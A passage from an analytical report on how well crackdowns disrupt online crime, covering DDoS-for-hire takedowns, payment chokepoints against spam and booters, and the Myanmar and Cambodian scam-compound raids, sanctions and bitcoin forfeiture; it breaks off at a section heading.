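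There is still decent evidence that the seizures had an effect. The first wave is the only one of the three periods in which all four counts fell significantly. Netscout also records attacks less typical of booters. At Christmas 2021, the regression shows these falling by about 20 percent along with the booter-style attacks, as they would in a holiday lull. In December 2022, it shows almost no fall in them beyond the usual pattern, although the raw count dipped.

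### What six weeks is worth

A 20 percent cut that lasts six weeks removes 0.20 × 6/52, or 2.3 percent, of a year's attacks, and a 40 percent cut removes 4.6 percent. Both figures assume that the cut stays at full strength for all six weeks. If it faded steadily to nothing over that time, it would remove half as many attacks, between 1.2 and 2.3 percent of the year's total. In Hopscotch's data, attacks later rose above their earlier level, so some customers may only have postponed them.

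Police could try to hold the cut by repeating the seizures before the effect wore off. If every wave worked as well as the first, the savings would add up like this:

| Waves per year | Weeks with fewer attacks | Cut in the year's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2.3–4.6% |
| 2 | 12 | 4.6–9.2% |
| 4 | 24 | 9.2–18.5% |
| 8.7 (one every six weeks) | 52 | 20–40% |

The first wave hit about half the market, so 8.7 waves of that size a year would mean seizing every booter more than four times a year on average. The two actual waves were 20 weeks apart, already a much faster pace than before, since the previous major operation was four years earlier. A wave every 20 weeks would suppress attacks 30 percent of the time and reduce the total by 6 to 12 percent.

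But the second wave did not work as well as the first. None of the four counts shows a significant fall after it. The decoy networks' counts are too noisy to tell us much (AmpPot's are compatible with anything from a 58 percent fall to a 9 percent rise), but Netscout's and the booters' own counts are steadier and make a fall of more than about 10 percent unlikely.

The second wave was also much smaller, with 11 booters against 48, and it did not fall at Christmas, so it isn't a fair test of whether repeated takedowns work. The operators' behaviour is more discouraging than the attack counts, because nearly half of them gave up after the first wave in December and none did after the second in May. The first wave probably removed the operators who were easiest to scare, and those who remained already had experience of coming back after a takedown. Vu and colleagues suggest either that takedowns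 only drive out weakly committed operators or that wearing down the rest would take many more waves. In December 2024 police seized another 27 booters.

A six-week window could also miss slower changes. Vu and colleagues found that users of HackForums, a large hacking forum, had largely stopped describing booters as legal, which many had done five years before, and that some now talked about the risk of arrest. If fewer teenagers start using booters as a result, the benefit would be spread over years and hard to attribute to any one operation.

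### Making booters harder to find

Some of the longest effects on record came from interfering with how customers found booters. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) used the same kind of regression on weekly attacks from June 2016 to April 2019. After the FBI seized 15 domains and three people were arrested in a December 2018 operation, attacks ran 32 percent below expectation for ten weeks, or 6.2 percent of a year's attacks by the arithmetic above. After the takedown of Webstresser, the biggest booter of its day, attacks fell 21 percent for three weeks, or 1.2 percent of a year's attacks. Attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled during that time, apparently as revenge on the Dutch police.

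In October 2016, after a phone call from an FBI agent, the owner of HackForums closed the section where booters (attack-for-hire websites) advertised and customers compared them. Attacks stayed 30 percent below the expected level for 13 weeks, a reduction equal to 7.5 percent of a year's total. The booters kept their servers and domains but lost their main place to advertise. A replacement forum opened a few months later and attracted only about 800 members.

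Collier and colleagues made these estimates by finding dips in the series and then matching them to news events. With 15 events on their timeline, some matches could be coincidences. Events were especially close together in autumn 2016. The alleged owners of a leading booter, vDOS, had been arrested in September, and a hacker had just published the code for a powerful attack tool called Mirai. The researchers acknowledge this problem and make only cautious claims about causes.

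Their best evidence concerns advertising, because it includes a comparison country. From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts that appeared when people in the UK searched for booters, warning them that the attacks were illegal. On an index that put both countries at 100 in June 2016, the slope of the trend in attacks during 2017 was 3.2 for British targets and 5.3 for American ones. During the campaign, the American slope rose to 6.8 and the British slope fell to −0.1, or flat. Attacks on British targets started to climb again only in August, about two months after the adverts stopped. The campaign cost a few thousand pounds, according to Vu and colleagues.

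A British court sentenced a teenager for offences connected with vDOS in the same week that the adverts began, which makes the comparison slightly less clear, although the dip after that sentencing lasted only about three weeks. Similar adverts elsewhere in Europe had mixed results. The approach also relied on customers who had something to lose and wrongly believed they were doing nothing illegal, whereas compound managers know fraud is a crime. The nearest equivalent in romance-baiting is to warn the victims, as FBI agents do in Operation Level Up.

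### PayPal closes the accounts

In 2014 most booters took payment through PayPal. Karami, Park and McCoy (2015), in *Stress Testing the Booters*, built software to visit booters' payment pages and record which PayPal accounts they used. After about six weeks, they began reporting the accounts to PayPal, which investigated and froze them, along with others it found itself. Operators also lost access to the money in their frozen accounts.

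Among the 23 booters in the study, the average life of a PayPal account fell from about eight days to three. Before the intervention, between 70 and 80 percent of the sites could take PayPal payments on a given day. That share dropped to around half within a day or two, fell further to about 10 percent, and then moved between 10 and 30 percent. Seven of the 23 sites shut down, and one left a notice blaming PayPal for forcing its owners to pay for servers out of their own pockets. The researchers had chosen booters that had PayPal working at least half the time beforehand, so some decline was likely anyway, but a drop this sudden was unlikely.

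Unlike the domain seizures, this pressure was continuous. One booter went through 22 PayPal accounts after the crackdown began, and the researchers kept finding and reporting them, so they lasted less than two days on average. Other booters hid their web address from PayPal by routing customers through an intermediate site. Some made customers open a support ticket before paying, which defeated the monitoring software but also put off people who wanted to buy instantly. Most added Bitcoin as a payment option.

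Bitcoin was a poor substitute for PayPal at vDOS, an attack-for-hire website. *Booted* (Brunt, Pandey and McCoy, 2017) analysed leaked records from the site, which had earned over $597,000 in two years. Its revenue peaked at more than $42,000 a month just before PayPal acted against it, and had fallen to just over $20,000 by the last full month in the records, according to a passage quoted by PYMNTS, a payments news outlet. Citing the same study, Collier and colleagues report that only 11 percent of the customers who had paid by PayPal switched to Bitcoin. Even so, vDOS probably stayed profitable until the arrests.

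Neither study shows that attacks fell across the whole market, and attacks grew steadily through 2017 and 2018 despite the loss of PayPal. Payment friction may also be less effective against romance-baiting, because victims often learn to buy Bitcoin with help from someone they have trusted for weeks, while a teenager who wants to knock an opponent offline tonight may not bother to learn.

### Three banks and 95 percent of the spam

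Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) had already argued for targeting payments in *Click Trajectories*. They collected nearly a billion web links from spam sent between August and October 2010, traced the domains and servers behind shops selling medicines, fake luxury goods and pirated software, and made test purchases from the shops. For 76 purchases, they identified the bank that had accepted the card payment on the shop's behalf. Only 13 banks were involved, and three of them handled payments for over 95 percent of the goods that spam advertised. Azerigazbank, in Azerbaijan, alone accounted for over 60 percent. These shares are based on the volume of spam for each shop, not its sales, and assume that each brand always used the bank identified in the test purchases.

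A concentrated service is a chokepoint only if it is also hard to replace. One Russian registrar, NauNet, had registered almost 40 percent of the domains, but a new domain could cost less than a dollar and spammers moved easily between registrars. Hosting was also cheap and plentiful. A new merchant account, however, took at least five days, and often weeks, because banks and payment processors had to vet the applicant. The researchers kept buying for another four months, during which many shops changed banks, but only one bank was new to the list. The researchers proposed that American card issuers refuse certain payments to the listed banks, since issuers could update such a blacklist faster than spammers could open accounts.

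Brand owners soon tested a different version of the idea by buying counterfeits of their own products, identifying the seller's merchant account, and complaining to the card networks, which could fine the seller's bank or ultimately cut it off. A bank with legitimate customers has a lot to lose from that. Scammers who collect in USDT don't need a merchant account, so similar pressure would have to fall on the victim's bank, the stablecoin issuer or whoever cashes out the coins.

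McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, followed 40 sales programmes, each supplying many spam-advertised shops, through two years of test purchases. Nearly all of the accounts that drew complaints disappeared within 30 days. What happened next depended on the business:

| Next purchase after an account went dead | Pharmacies, no complaint | Pharmacies, complaint | Software, no complaint | Software, complaint |
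|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Different bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
| No further successful purchase | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |

Complaints about pharmacies mostly led them to switch banks, while complaints about pirated software more than doubled the share of cases in which the researchers could never buy again. The software figure rests on only 16 accounts, but people in the trade were also announcing on Russian-language forums that the programmes had closed. McCoy and colleagues attribute the difference to persistence. One large software company pursued every programme and then every replacement account, so a bank that took on such a client could expect trouble at once. Complaints about pharmacies were less consistent, and the pharmacies were richer and better organised.

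Some sellers still found ways to keep taking payments. Two software programmes kept their banks by dropping the complaining company's products, which left it with no grounds to complain. Pharmacies disguised their sales as cosmetics or groceries, and the share of their transactions carrying a false category code rose from about 10 percent in 2010 to nearly 70 percent by the end of the study. They also tried to screen out undercover buyers by telephoning new customers or demanding photo ID, and in one case a prescription. The screening protected their bank accounts but drove away real customers. One advertiser who worked on commission for a pharmacy programme complained that only about a tenth of his orders were going through.

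## Myanmar: cutting power and internet, and raiding compounds

Nobody publishes weekly counts of fraud from Myanmar like those for booter attacks, so anyone judging the disruptions there has to rely on satellite images, internet statistics and what residents tell reporters. That evidence is fairly good on buildings and internet connections, but there is very little on how much victims lost.

Most of the disruption has hit two border areas. Around Myawaddy, opposite the Thai town of Mae Sot, an estimated 27 scam centres, including the KK Park and Shwe Kokko complexes, line the Moei River. Kokang, on the Chinese border, had over 100 compounds until armed groups attacked it in late 2023.

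### Thailand turns off the power

At 9 a.m. on 5 February 2025, Thailand stopped supplying electricity to five border areas of Myanmar, including parts of Myawaddy, Tachileik and Payathonzu. It also cut their internet links and fuel supplies. Traffickers had recently lured a Chinese actor, Wang Xing, to Thailand with a fake casting call and taken him to a scam centre in Myanmar. The power cut came hours before the Thai prime minister's official visit to China (Fortune, 2025).

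The lights stayed on in at least one town that day, apparently because residents generated their own electricity, according to Radio Free Asia's *Thailand cuts power to Myanmar's scam centers in anti-crime push* (2025). Asia News Network's *Will Thailand successfully end call-centre gangs after utility cuts?* (2025) reported that electricity use in Shwe Kokko had dropped by 40 percent within a week.

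Ordinary residents were less able to cope than the compounds, because a compound that takes in hundreds of dollars per worker per day can pay far more for diesel than a household or a clinic can. The Nation's *Myawaddy in chaos after Thailand cuts power to Myanmar scam towns* (2025) describes turmoil in households, hospitals and businesses. Locals told Frontier Myanmar that the fuel ban hurt most because it caused shortages and raised prices. A furniture seller across the river in Mae Sot thought she had lost a quarter of her sales.

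Thailand also wanted to force Myanmar to act against the gangs, a Thai security source said, and the pressure from the cut may have been more effective than the loss of power itself. China was pressing the militias that guard the compounds at the same time. That month the militias vowed to eradicate scamming and released around 7,000 people. But a senior Thai police official said up to 100,000 people might still be working in the compounds, according to an AFP investigation, *Myanmar scam cities booming despite crackdown*, published in The Citizen. AFP's satellite images showed rapid building work at several compounds weeks later. Within seven months KK Park had a new section, and at least five new ferry crossings had appeared to supply the centres from the Thai side.

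### The switch to Starlink

SpaceX's Starlink service has no licence in Myanmar, but scammers were using it before Thailand cut the cables. The United States Institute of Peace's 2024 analysis, *Myanmar Scam Hubs Revive Fast After China Eases Pressure on Junta*, describes Shwe Kokko as increasingly dependent on Starlink to get around shutdowns. California prosecutors warned SpaceX in July 2024 and received no reply. The International Justice Mission, an anti-slavery charity, used mobile phone data to count 2,492 Starlink connections at eight compounds in April 2025, more than double the number a year earlier, according to the Stimson Center's *Lifeline or Liability?*. The Thai cut therefore probably sped up a switch to Starlink that had already begun.

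APNIC, the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, estimates how many people use each provider in a country. AFP reported APNIC's Starlink estimates in The Citizen and in Malay Mail's *Scam crackdown slashes Starlink connections in Myanmar* (2025).

| 2025 | Starlink in Myanmar (APNIC estimates) | What else happened |
|---|---|---|
| Early February | Too little traffic to make the list | Thailand cuts power, fuel and internet |
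| Late April | 56th-largest provider | |
| 26 June | Largest provider for the first time | |
| July to September | Largest on almost every day, with up to 14% of users | |
| From end of September | Share falling | |
| 20–22 October | | Army announces KK Park raid; SpaceX disables over 2,500 terminals |
| 9–10 November | Fourth-largest, with under 7% of users | |

SpaceX's action can explain only a small part of the fall in Starlink's share of Myanmar's internet users from 14 to 7 percent. The fall began about three weeks before SpaceX announced that it had disabled the terminals, which it said were near suspected scam centres. The fall was also far too large for the disabled terminals to explain. If Myanmar has 20 million internet users, which is probably an underestimate, Starlink would have lost 1.4 million of them, or 560 for every terminal that SpaceX disabled. Either most of the fall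 had another cause or the estimates are unreliable.

Most of Starlink's users in Myanmar can't have been scammers. The Stimson Center cites a finding that 80 of the country's 330 cities lack conventional internet access, and doctors, journalists and aid workers rely on satellite links. SpaceX could have blocked Starlink across the whole country, but that would have cut off these users too. Disabling individual terminals avoids this, but SpaceX has to find each one first.

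SpaceX apparently missed some terminals at KK Park and at another compound, Deko Park. In November the US Justice Department issued seizure warrants for more terminals, and SpaceX later took part in the Disruption Week of May 2026. Yet in spring 2026, over half of the new or growing compounds that the Associated Press examined were using Starlink. SpaceX can switch off any terminal, but a compound that loses its terminals can buy others on a thriving black market, and those will work until SpaceX identifies them.

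### KK Park, Shwe Kokko and the argument over staging

On 20 October 2025, Myanmar's military government announced that it had raided KK Park and seized 30 Starlink terminals. AFP had photographed nearly 80 on a single roof there. PBS NewsHour's *Why Southeast Asia's online scam industry is so hard to shut down* (2026) reports that about 1,500 workers fled to Thailand and that work at other centres continued without interruption. Three weeks after the raid, AFP's satellite images showed damage to around 100 buildings, but three-quarters of the site looked intact.

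Many observers think the raid was for show. A KK Park worker told the New York Times that her company had already rented a new building in Myawaddy (cited in Scherling 2026, *Amid Crackdown, Few Signs of a Slowdown in Scam Compounds*). Survivors of compounds in the region have also told the UN human rights office that operators were warned of raids in advance.

The junta moved on to Shwe Kokko in 2026. Officials inspected more than 300 structures there and said 77 housed scams, according to Karen News' *Junta demolishes more telecom scam buildings in Shwe Kokko* (2026). The junta said it had demolished 56 of them by 11 June and 69 by 6 July. A resident quoted in Burma News International's *Myanmar junta claims it demolished nearly 60 cyber scam buildings* called the buildings "empty shells" on the riverbank that operators had stripped and abandoned long before. He said vehicles carrying scam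 workers passed through checkpoints without inspection, while soldiers searched ordinary people.

The residents are anonymous and spoke to news outlets hostile to the junta. But the satellite evidence of growth elsewhere comes from international news agencies, and the junta has a financial motive to limit its crackdown. *Checkpoints, conflict and scam logistics* (Peng, 2026) cites an estimate that Shwe Kokko earned $192 million a year in profit, which the army shared with the Karen Border Guard Force. This militia controls the area and renamed itself the Karen National Army in 2024.

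The demolitions probably still set the operators back somewhat. One local source said that by June the militia had stopped guarding the scam hubs directly, although it did not arrest anyone. A Myawaddy resident quoted in Burma News International's *Scam Operations Persist in Myanmar's Myawaddy Despite Junta's Staged Crackdowns* said the scale of scamming was "slightly reduced". By 8 November, state media were reporting that 90 percent of Shwe Kokko's six-storey scam and gambling buildings and 30 percent of the five-storey ones had been destroyed. Even if the junta chose empty buildings and warned the tenants first, the demolitions left operators with fewer places to return to.

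Many operators moved. Burma News International's *Myanmar Militia Relocating Chinese Scam Operations to KNU Territory Near Thai Border* reported that in September 2026 the militia was hiring local vehicles and providing armed escorts to take them out of Shwe Kokko. Others went to Payathonzu, which is 231 kilometres south of Myawaddy and one of the places where Thailand had cut the power 21 months earlier. DVB's *Exodus in Karen State's Shwe Kokko as Chinese-run cyber scams relocate* (2026) reported that soldiers and militiamen at three checkpoints on the way charged at least 100,000 baht, about $3,000, for each Chinese national. At the rough estimate of $350 a day per scammer, that is about nine days' takings, a real cost but not enough to put a profitable crew out of business.

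Some crews have left the border. Between 12 and 22 November 2026, police arrested more than 220 people in three raids in Yangon, Myanmar's largest city. DVB's *Myanmar authorities scrutinize foreigners in Yangon as scam syndicates shift* (2026) describes 105 people who had allegedly been running scams from one residence since May, with separate teams for fraud, security, food supplies and cooking. A house in Yangon shares its power and internet networks with its neighbours, so nobody can cut it off the way Thailand cut off Myawaddy, and police have to find it before they can raid it.

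### Why the disruption in Kokang went deeper

In Kokang, a territory about the size of Rhode Island, a militia allied with the junta protected the compounds, which held an estimated 20,000 to 30,000 people against their will. China demanded their release, but by mid-October 2023 the militia had freed only 377, according to USIP.

On 27 October 2023 three armed groups launched Operation 1027, an offensive against the junta. One of them, the Myanmar National Democratic Alliance Army (MNDAA), had ruled Kokang until the army drove it out in 2009. It announced that it would retake the territory and destroy the "telecom-fraud militias". China tacitly supported the offensive, according to International Crisis Group's *Scam Centres and Ceasefires* (2024). ABC 17 News' *How online scam warlords have made China start to lose patience* reported that by late November authorities in Myanmar had handed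 31,000 suspects to China since a joint crackdown began in September, most of them after the offensive started. The United States Institute of Peace later put the number who left Kokang for China in late 2023 at 45,000 Chinese and some 4,000 other foreigners. This total is seven times the number that the militias around Myawaddy released in February 2025. It is also well above the estimate of captives, perhaps because many workers had gone to Kokang willingly.

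Peng, who did fieldwork on both borders, argues that three conditions coincided in Kokang. China treated the scams as a security problem and wanted the militia gone. The MNDAA could seize and hold the border crossings and roads. And the border controls China had built up during the pandemic helped the MNDAA.

Myawaddy never met all these conditions at once. In April 2024 the armed wing of the Karen National Union (KNU), a rebel movement, captured army positions in the town, and the KNU promised to suppress the compounds. Its fighters withdrew within weeks under air and artillery strikes, and the Karen militia helped the army to return. The KNU also had its own business ties with compound operators. By the end of that year, the army, the militia, the KNU and several other groups ran more than 50 checkpoints on one road out of Myawaddy, so an operator who fell out with one group could pay another.

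Money probably mattered as well. Four months after the offensive began, the MNDAA reopened Kokang's main border crossing, where about 200 trucks a day entered China, and reportedly kept 70 percent of the tax. Because it depended on legal trade with China, the MNDAA had a lot to lose by letting scammers back in. The Karen militia had no comparable reason to give up its income from Shwe Kokko.

Armed protection was therefore much closer to a chokepoint in Kokang than electricity was in Myawaddy. A compound that loses grid power can buy a generator, but one whose armed protectors lose a war can't replace them where it is. Its managers can, however, move to a place where a different armed group will protect them.

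Many scam centres relocated. The South China Morning Post reported that surviving centres were moving to new sites along the Chinese border within a week of the first attacks. Peng's satellite images show a site further inside Shan State that was empty in 2022 and built up by 2024. Most scam businesses in Shwe Kokko had themselves halted in October 2023, but they restarted about five months later, at the end of March 2024, with operators from Kokang's capital among them, according to Karen News' *Telecom Scamming Operations Restart in Shwe Kokko* (2024).

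China changed its policy at about the same time, so it is hard to say how much of this recovery was inevitable. As the junta lost more ground in 2024, Chinese leaders began to worry that it would collapse. The United States Institute of Peace argues that China then eased its pressure and supported the junta's police, which let the industry expand under the Karen militia. On that view, the displacement happened partly because China eased off too early. Continued pressure might have made Shwe Kokko less attractive to the operators leaving Kokang, but China would have risked the fall of a government it wanted to keep.

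### Did China's crackdown redirect scammers to Americans?

*China's cyberscam crackdown pushed syndicates to target Americans* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that several analysts believe China protected its own citizens at the expense of everyone else. The syndicates had a plausible motive to avoid Chinese victims. Kokang's ruling families had lost their territory after defrauding Chinese people, and in September 2025 a Chinese court sentenced 11 members of a Kokang syndicate to death. No other country has threatened scam bosses with anything similar.

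Jason Tower, a Myanmar specialist at the research group GI-TOC, gives the most detailed account. Chinese courts indicted over 78,000 people for online scams in 2024, nearly 54 percent more than in 2023. He quotes scammers who boast that they cheat only foreigners. Their slang for this, *sha yang pan*, plays on the Chinese term for pig butchering. Chinese police have had to run campaigns explaining that defrauding foreigners is also a crime. A worker freed from the compounds told AFP that his last job there was sending unsolicited messages to people in the United States.

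The US Treasury estimated that Americans lost $10 billion to Southeast Asian scams in 2024, up 66 percent in a year, as this theory predicts. But for the theory to hold, Chinese losses to the same syndicates must also have fallen, and the evidence for that is mainly analysts' judgement rather than published figures for losses over time.

There are several other reasons why American losses might have risen:

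- The industry was growing anyway. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime attributed its global spread partly to natural expansion and partly to hedging against future crackdowns, according to Scoop's *Cyberfraud in the Mekong reaches inflection point, UNODC reveals*.
- The workforce had changed. Most early workers were Chinese or came from Chinese-speaking countries, but recruiters now draw on at least 56 countries. Many of the newer workers could write to an American far more easily than to someone in Chengdu.
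- Translation software and chatbots spread through the compounds in the same years and made foreign victims easier to reach.
- China may have become better at protecting potential victims at home, which would have made them less profitable even without any raids in Myanmar.

The timing is also evidence against a simple switch in targets. Americans' reported losses to cryptocurrency investment fraud were already in the billions of dollars in 2023, and most of that money must have been lost before Operation 1027 began in late October. One of Tower's own examples, a syndicate that defrauded over 66,000 Indians, started in June 2023. Some scammers also still target Chinese people. The group that police arrested in the Yangon residence in November 2026 allegedly used Chinese-language apps for its frauds and recruited Chinese speakers.

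The crackdown probably redirected some fraud, because it gave syndicates an unusually strong reason to avoid Chinese victims. But it is unlikely to explain the whole rise in American losses. To find out how much it explains, researchers would need monthly figures on victims' nationalities from before and after the crackdown, ideally both for syndicates in Kokang and for others that China did not threaten.

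### What happened to the workers

Sun, AFP's name for the man who sent messages to Americans, is a villager from south-western China. He said kidnappers seized him in Mae Sot in June 2024 and took him across the river, where a scam centre bought him for 650,000 baht, about $20,000. A deformed finger slowed his typing, so his bosses kept selling him to other compounds. On 12 February 2025, a week after Thailand cut the power, armed men drove him to a militia camp and put him on a ferry to Thailand within hours. China flew him home under police guard and treated him as a suspect.

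More than 700 Ethiopians who had come out of the Myawaddy compounds waited much longer, as Thailand needed months to get a response from Ethiopian officials, according to GI-TOC (2025). GI-TOC believes that syndicates deliberately recruit people from countries with few diplomats to help them. It also estimates that more than 100 Chinese families paid "extraction" fees for relatives in 2025 to middlemen with ties to the armed groups or the syndicates. Self-styled rescuers quoted prices in the tens of thousands of dollars to AFP, and some rescuers took payment and did nothing.

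When operators relocate, they often take captive workers with them. The KK Park company that had rented a new building planned to move any workers who didn't want to flee. DVB reports that scam networks have sent trafficked workers south along with their equipment, and in October 2026 Thai police received two Japanese nationals who had been forced to work in a Payathonzu compound. Charities also have less money to help people who escape. Global Alms, which runs a shelter and a hotline in north-western Thailand, had its US State Department funding frozen in 2025.

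Freed workers can also return to fraud. China has convicted over 120,000 people for scamming since early 2023, and a criminal record makes it almost impossible for them to find legitimate work there. According to Tower, some of those China has released now run small scam operations inside the country that target people in the United States, India and Japan.

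## Cambodia: sanctions, arrests and the relocation of operators

War removed the armed protectors of Kokang's scam compounds. Cambodia's compounds operated under a functioning national government, and in October 2025 the United States and Britain tried to disrupt them by targeting one alleged owner and his fortune.

Chen Zhi emigrated from China, became a Cambodian citizen and founded the Prince Group, a real estate, finance and entertainment conglomerate. US prosecutors say it also ran forced-labour compounds across Cambodia. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chairman of Prince Group Indicted for Operating Cambodian Forced Labor Scam Compounds*, Chen kept ledgers recording each compound's profits and which scam ran in each room. In one message about beating workers, he allegedly wrote that they should not be "beaten to death". He denies the charges.

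### What the sanctions reached

On 14 October 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned 146 targets within the group, and Britain sanctioned Chen and his main associates. The Treasury's *U.S. and U.K. Take Largest Action Ever Targeting Cybercriminal Networks* attributes at least ten compounds to the group. The US sanctions block the targets' property in the United States or in American hands, along with that of any company in which sanctioned people own half or more. Foreign banks that keep dealing with such people risk penalties themselves, so an owner may struggle to invest, move or spend what his compounds earn, though sanctions don't stop his workers from sending messages. In November, authorities in Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand and Taiwan froze nearly $700 million of the group's assets, according to an article from the Lowy Institute (2026), an Australian think tank.

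Hu Xiaowei, reputedly Chen's second-in-command, was on the October list under only one of his four identities, "Chen Xiaoer", according to OCCRP's *US Slaps New Round of Sanctions on Cambodia's Prince Group*. The U.S. Treasury added the other three in June 2026, along with many of the companies around him. Its *Treasury Further Dismantles Overseas Scam Operations Targeting Americans* says that one of these companies, an asset manager in Hong Kong, had received millions of dollars that probably came from scam victims. A subordinate controlled 11 British companies, including Terra Cotta Warriors Isle of Dogs Ltd. For eight months, a bank that checked its customers against the list could easily have missed all of these identities and companies.

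### The bitcoin

On the day of the sanctions, prosecutors filed a civil forfeiture case for about 127,271 bitcoin, then worth roughly $15 billion, the largest forfeiture action in the Justice Department's history. Civil forfeiture is a lawsuit against property, so the complaint (U.S. Department of Justice, 2025) names the bitcoin as the defendant, and prosecutors can win without convicting the owner. They allege that Chen used stolen money to fund bitcoin mining and boasted that the profit was considerable "because there is no cost".

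The United States already held the coins when it filed the case, and it hasn't explained how it got them. Someone took them from their owner in December 2020, when they were worth $3.5 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *US's Mysterious $15 Billion Crypto Haul Faces Questions in Court* (2026). Chen's side says hackers stole them from LuBian, a mining business. A Chinese state agency has suggested that the hackers worked for the US government.

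The date of the theft matters more than the thief's identity in judging whether the forfeiture disrupted the scams. If the coins were Chen's, he lost $3.5 billion in 2020, yet almost five years later the Treasury still called his group a dominant player in Cambodia's scam economy. The forfeiture case can't have deprived the compounds of working capital, because they were already operating without that money. It might still deter other owners or compensate victims.

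Compensation looks a long way off. By late March 2026 a fall in the price of bitcoin had reduced the coins' value to about $9 billion, still more than a year of cryptocurrency investment fraud losses reported to the FBI. Dozens of parties were claiming the coins, and the court had not decided who would get them. Chen had asked the judge to dismiss the case, and prosecutors had replied that he had no standing to ask. A judge had also ruled that people injured in the 9/11 attacks could pursue the coins as alleged Iranian property, according to Law360's docket page for *United States of America v. Approximately 127,271 bitcoin* (2025).

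Scam victims had made less progress. The Justice Department rejected claims by lawyers for hundreds of them, according to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists' *Questions swirl around US plans for record $15B Prince Group crypto seizure*. Asia Times reported that one of the department's reasons was a lack of specific evidence connecting the victims' losses to the seized coins. Few victims could provide it, because they would have to trace their money through launderers and a mining company into particular wallets, years after sending it. One US senator has suggested putting some of the coins into the government's bitcoin reserve.

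### Chen's arrest and the exodus

Cambodian police arrested Chen on 6 January 2026. Cambodia stripped him of his citizenship and titles and sent him to China, so the United States, which had charged him, couldn't put him on trial. Police also arrested Kuong Li, another alleged scam boss. Within about two weeks, thousands of people had escaped or been released from compounds. Protos' *Cambodian scam rings facing disruption since kingpin's arrest* relays reports of releases and escape attempts at ten sites.

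Many compounds emptied before police arrived. Franceschini, Bo and colleagues (2026) report in *Southeast Asia's whack-a-mole scam economy* that the authorities raided some operations, but that many others shut down to wait out the crackdown and released their staff or moved them elsewhere. In some places workers overpowered the guards, or walked out through open gates after the bosses had fled.

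Franceschini and colleagues think the sanctions "may have tipped the balance" towards Chen's arrest, which came 12 weeks later. This is plausible because sanctions make a tycoon a liability to the politicians and bankers around him. But Cambodia had ordered its nationwide crackdown in July 2025, three months before the sanctions. China also had its own reasons for wanting Chen, and the death of a South Korean man at a compound on Bokor mountain had embarrassed the police into acting there. The United States had sanctioned another Cambodian tycoon, Ly Yong Phat, in September 2024 without a similar result, and nine months later human rights researchers could still list 53 compounds.

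### How many compounds closed

On 28 August 2026, the Cambodian government's anti-scam commission announced that the country no longer hosted any scam compounds, after police had investigated 793 suspected locations and raided 624 since July 2025, according to ABC News' *Cambodia claims it has wiped out online scam compounds* (2026). CNA's *Cambodia says it shut down over 700 cyberscam compounds* (2026) reported the same announcement as more than 700 closures. But according to the Lowy Institute article, the authorities raided 2,709 suspected scam locations in just two weeks of February, over four times the official total of raids for nearly 14 months. Perhaps the February figure includes quick inspections of ordinary flats and shops. Nobody outside the government can check, because it hasn't published a list of the sites and what happened at each one.

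The best independent list is in Amnesty International's *Falling Through the Cracks* (2026), which covers July 2025 to April 2026. It reports evidence that police or other officials entered 24 of the 86 compounds Amnesty had confirmed, or 28 percent. At seven more, it records mass releases or escapes with no police reported. It found no sign of either at the remaining 55 compounds, almost two-thirds of the total.

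This doesn't prove that the other 55 stayed open. Amnesty International notes that officials may have intervened at places where it found no evidence of it. Its researchers visited the sites between June and December 2025, before Chen's arrest, so they relied on interviews, videos and rescue records for the months that mattered most. The research ended four months before the government declared victory. The Straits Times' *Cambodia scam centres persist despite crackdown, report says* (2026) described the 86 compounds as operating in April, "up from 53 a year earlier", but the increase reflects researchers identifying 33 more sites, which were not necessarily newly opened.

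The evidence on a few individual sites is firmer. Testimony and rescue records show that managers at three of the 24 compounds that officials entered were still holding people afterwards. Police investigated a compound in Chrey Thum in August 2022, after a mass escape in which a young man died, but it was still holding trafficked workers in early 2026. By contrast, a compound at O'Smach on the Thai border seems to have closed for good, or at least for as long as the Thai army stays. Thai forces bombed and occupied the area in December 2025 during a border conflict. None of these accounts gives a date on which a closed compound reopened, so nobody can calculate a recovery time for Cambodia like the one Vu and colleagues calculated for booters.

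Smaller operations carried on in the capital. In The Star's *After the raids, Asia's billion-dollar scam trade flickers back*, a Chinese food seller in Phnom Penh describes delivering pork and rice to regular customers in a high-rise where the lights stay on at night. This is thin evidence, since it relies on his belief that he can recognise a scam manager. But less than four weeks after the government announced that the compounds were gone, Phnom Penh police showed journalists AI image-manipulation software after an operation against scam centres in the city. The government's August statement may still have been accurate, because it claimed the eradication of "large-scale" operations, which would not include a team in a rented flat.

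### Protection and advance warning

Franceschini and colleagues argue that scam operations need stability and the protection of local elites, contrary to the common assumption that they thrive in chaos. Compound owners seem to pay for this protection. The indictment accuses Chen and his executives of bribing officials to keep the police away. In April 2026 the US Treasury sanctioned a Cambodian senator, Kok An, and what it called his criminal network.

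Protection can give compound managers time to move workers before a raid. Amnesty International found at least four occasions on which managers moved people to avoid a raid, probably after police tipped them off. In early 2026, managers at the Chrey Thum compound told workers to get into a car because "police were on their way". One of the workers was Winta, an East African woman whom traffickers had first taken at 16. They drove all day across the country to a site near Poipet that she said looked like a military base. Another survivor, whose photographs Amnesty matched to the location, said that a car with military number plates had led the way. At another compound, a Kenyan survivor said, managers told workers not to hang their washing outside when police were due.

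Under Cambodia's July 2025 order, officials who failed to stop scam centres would lose their jobs. Nearly a year later, it was still unclear who, if anyone, had been held to account, according to Khaosod English's *Cambodia vowed to fire officials who failed to stop scam centres* (2026). The anti-scam commission said in August that it had taken strict legal action against "involved officials", but the figures ABC News reported from its announcement covered raids, suspects and deportations, with no number for officials. The government rejects Amnesty's findings, citing its continuing enforcement and the difficulty of fighting transnational networks, according to Interaksyon's *Amnesty says Cambodia scam centers still operating despite crackdowns* (2026).

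Chen had years to build political connections, but they didn't protect him. If the officials who sold protection are still in their posts, though, another owner can buy it from them. In *Cambodia's Scam Crackdown Has Failed to Stop the Industry's Global Spread*, Mark Taylor, who used to run an anti-trafficking programme in Cambodia, tells the journalist Le (2026) that the crackdown closed buildings and arrested forced labourers while avoiding the vast majority of the bosses.

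### Where the operators went

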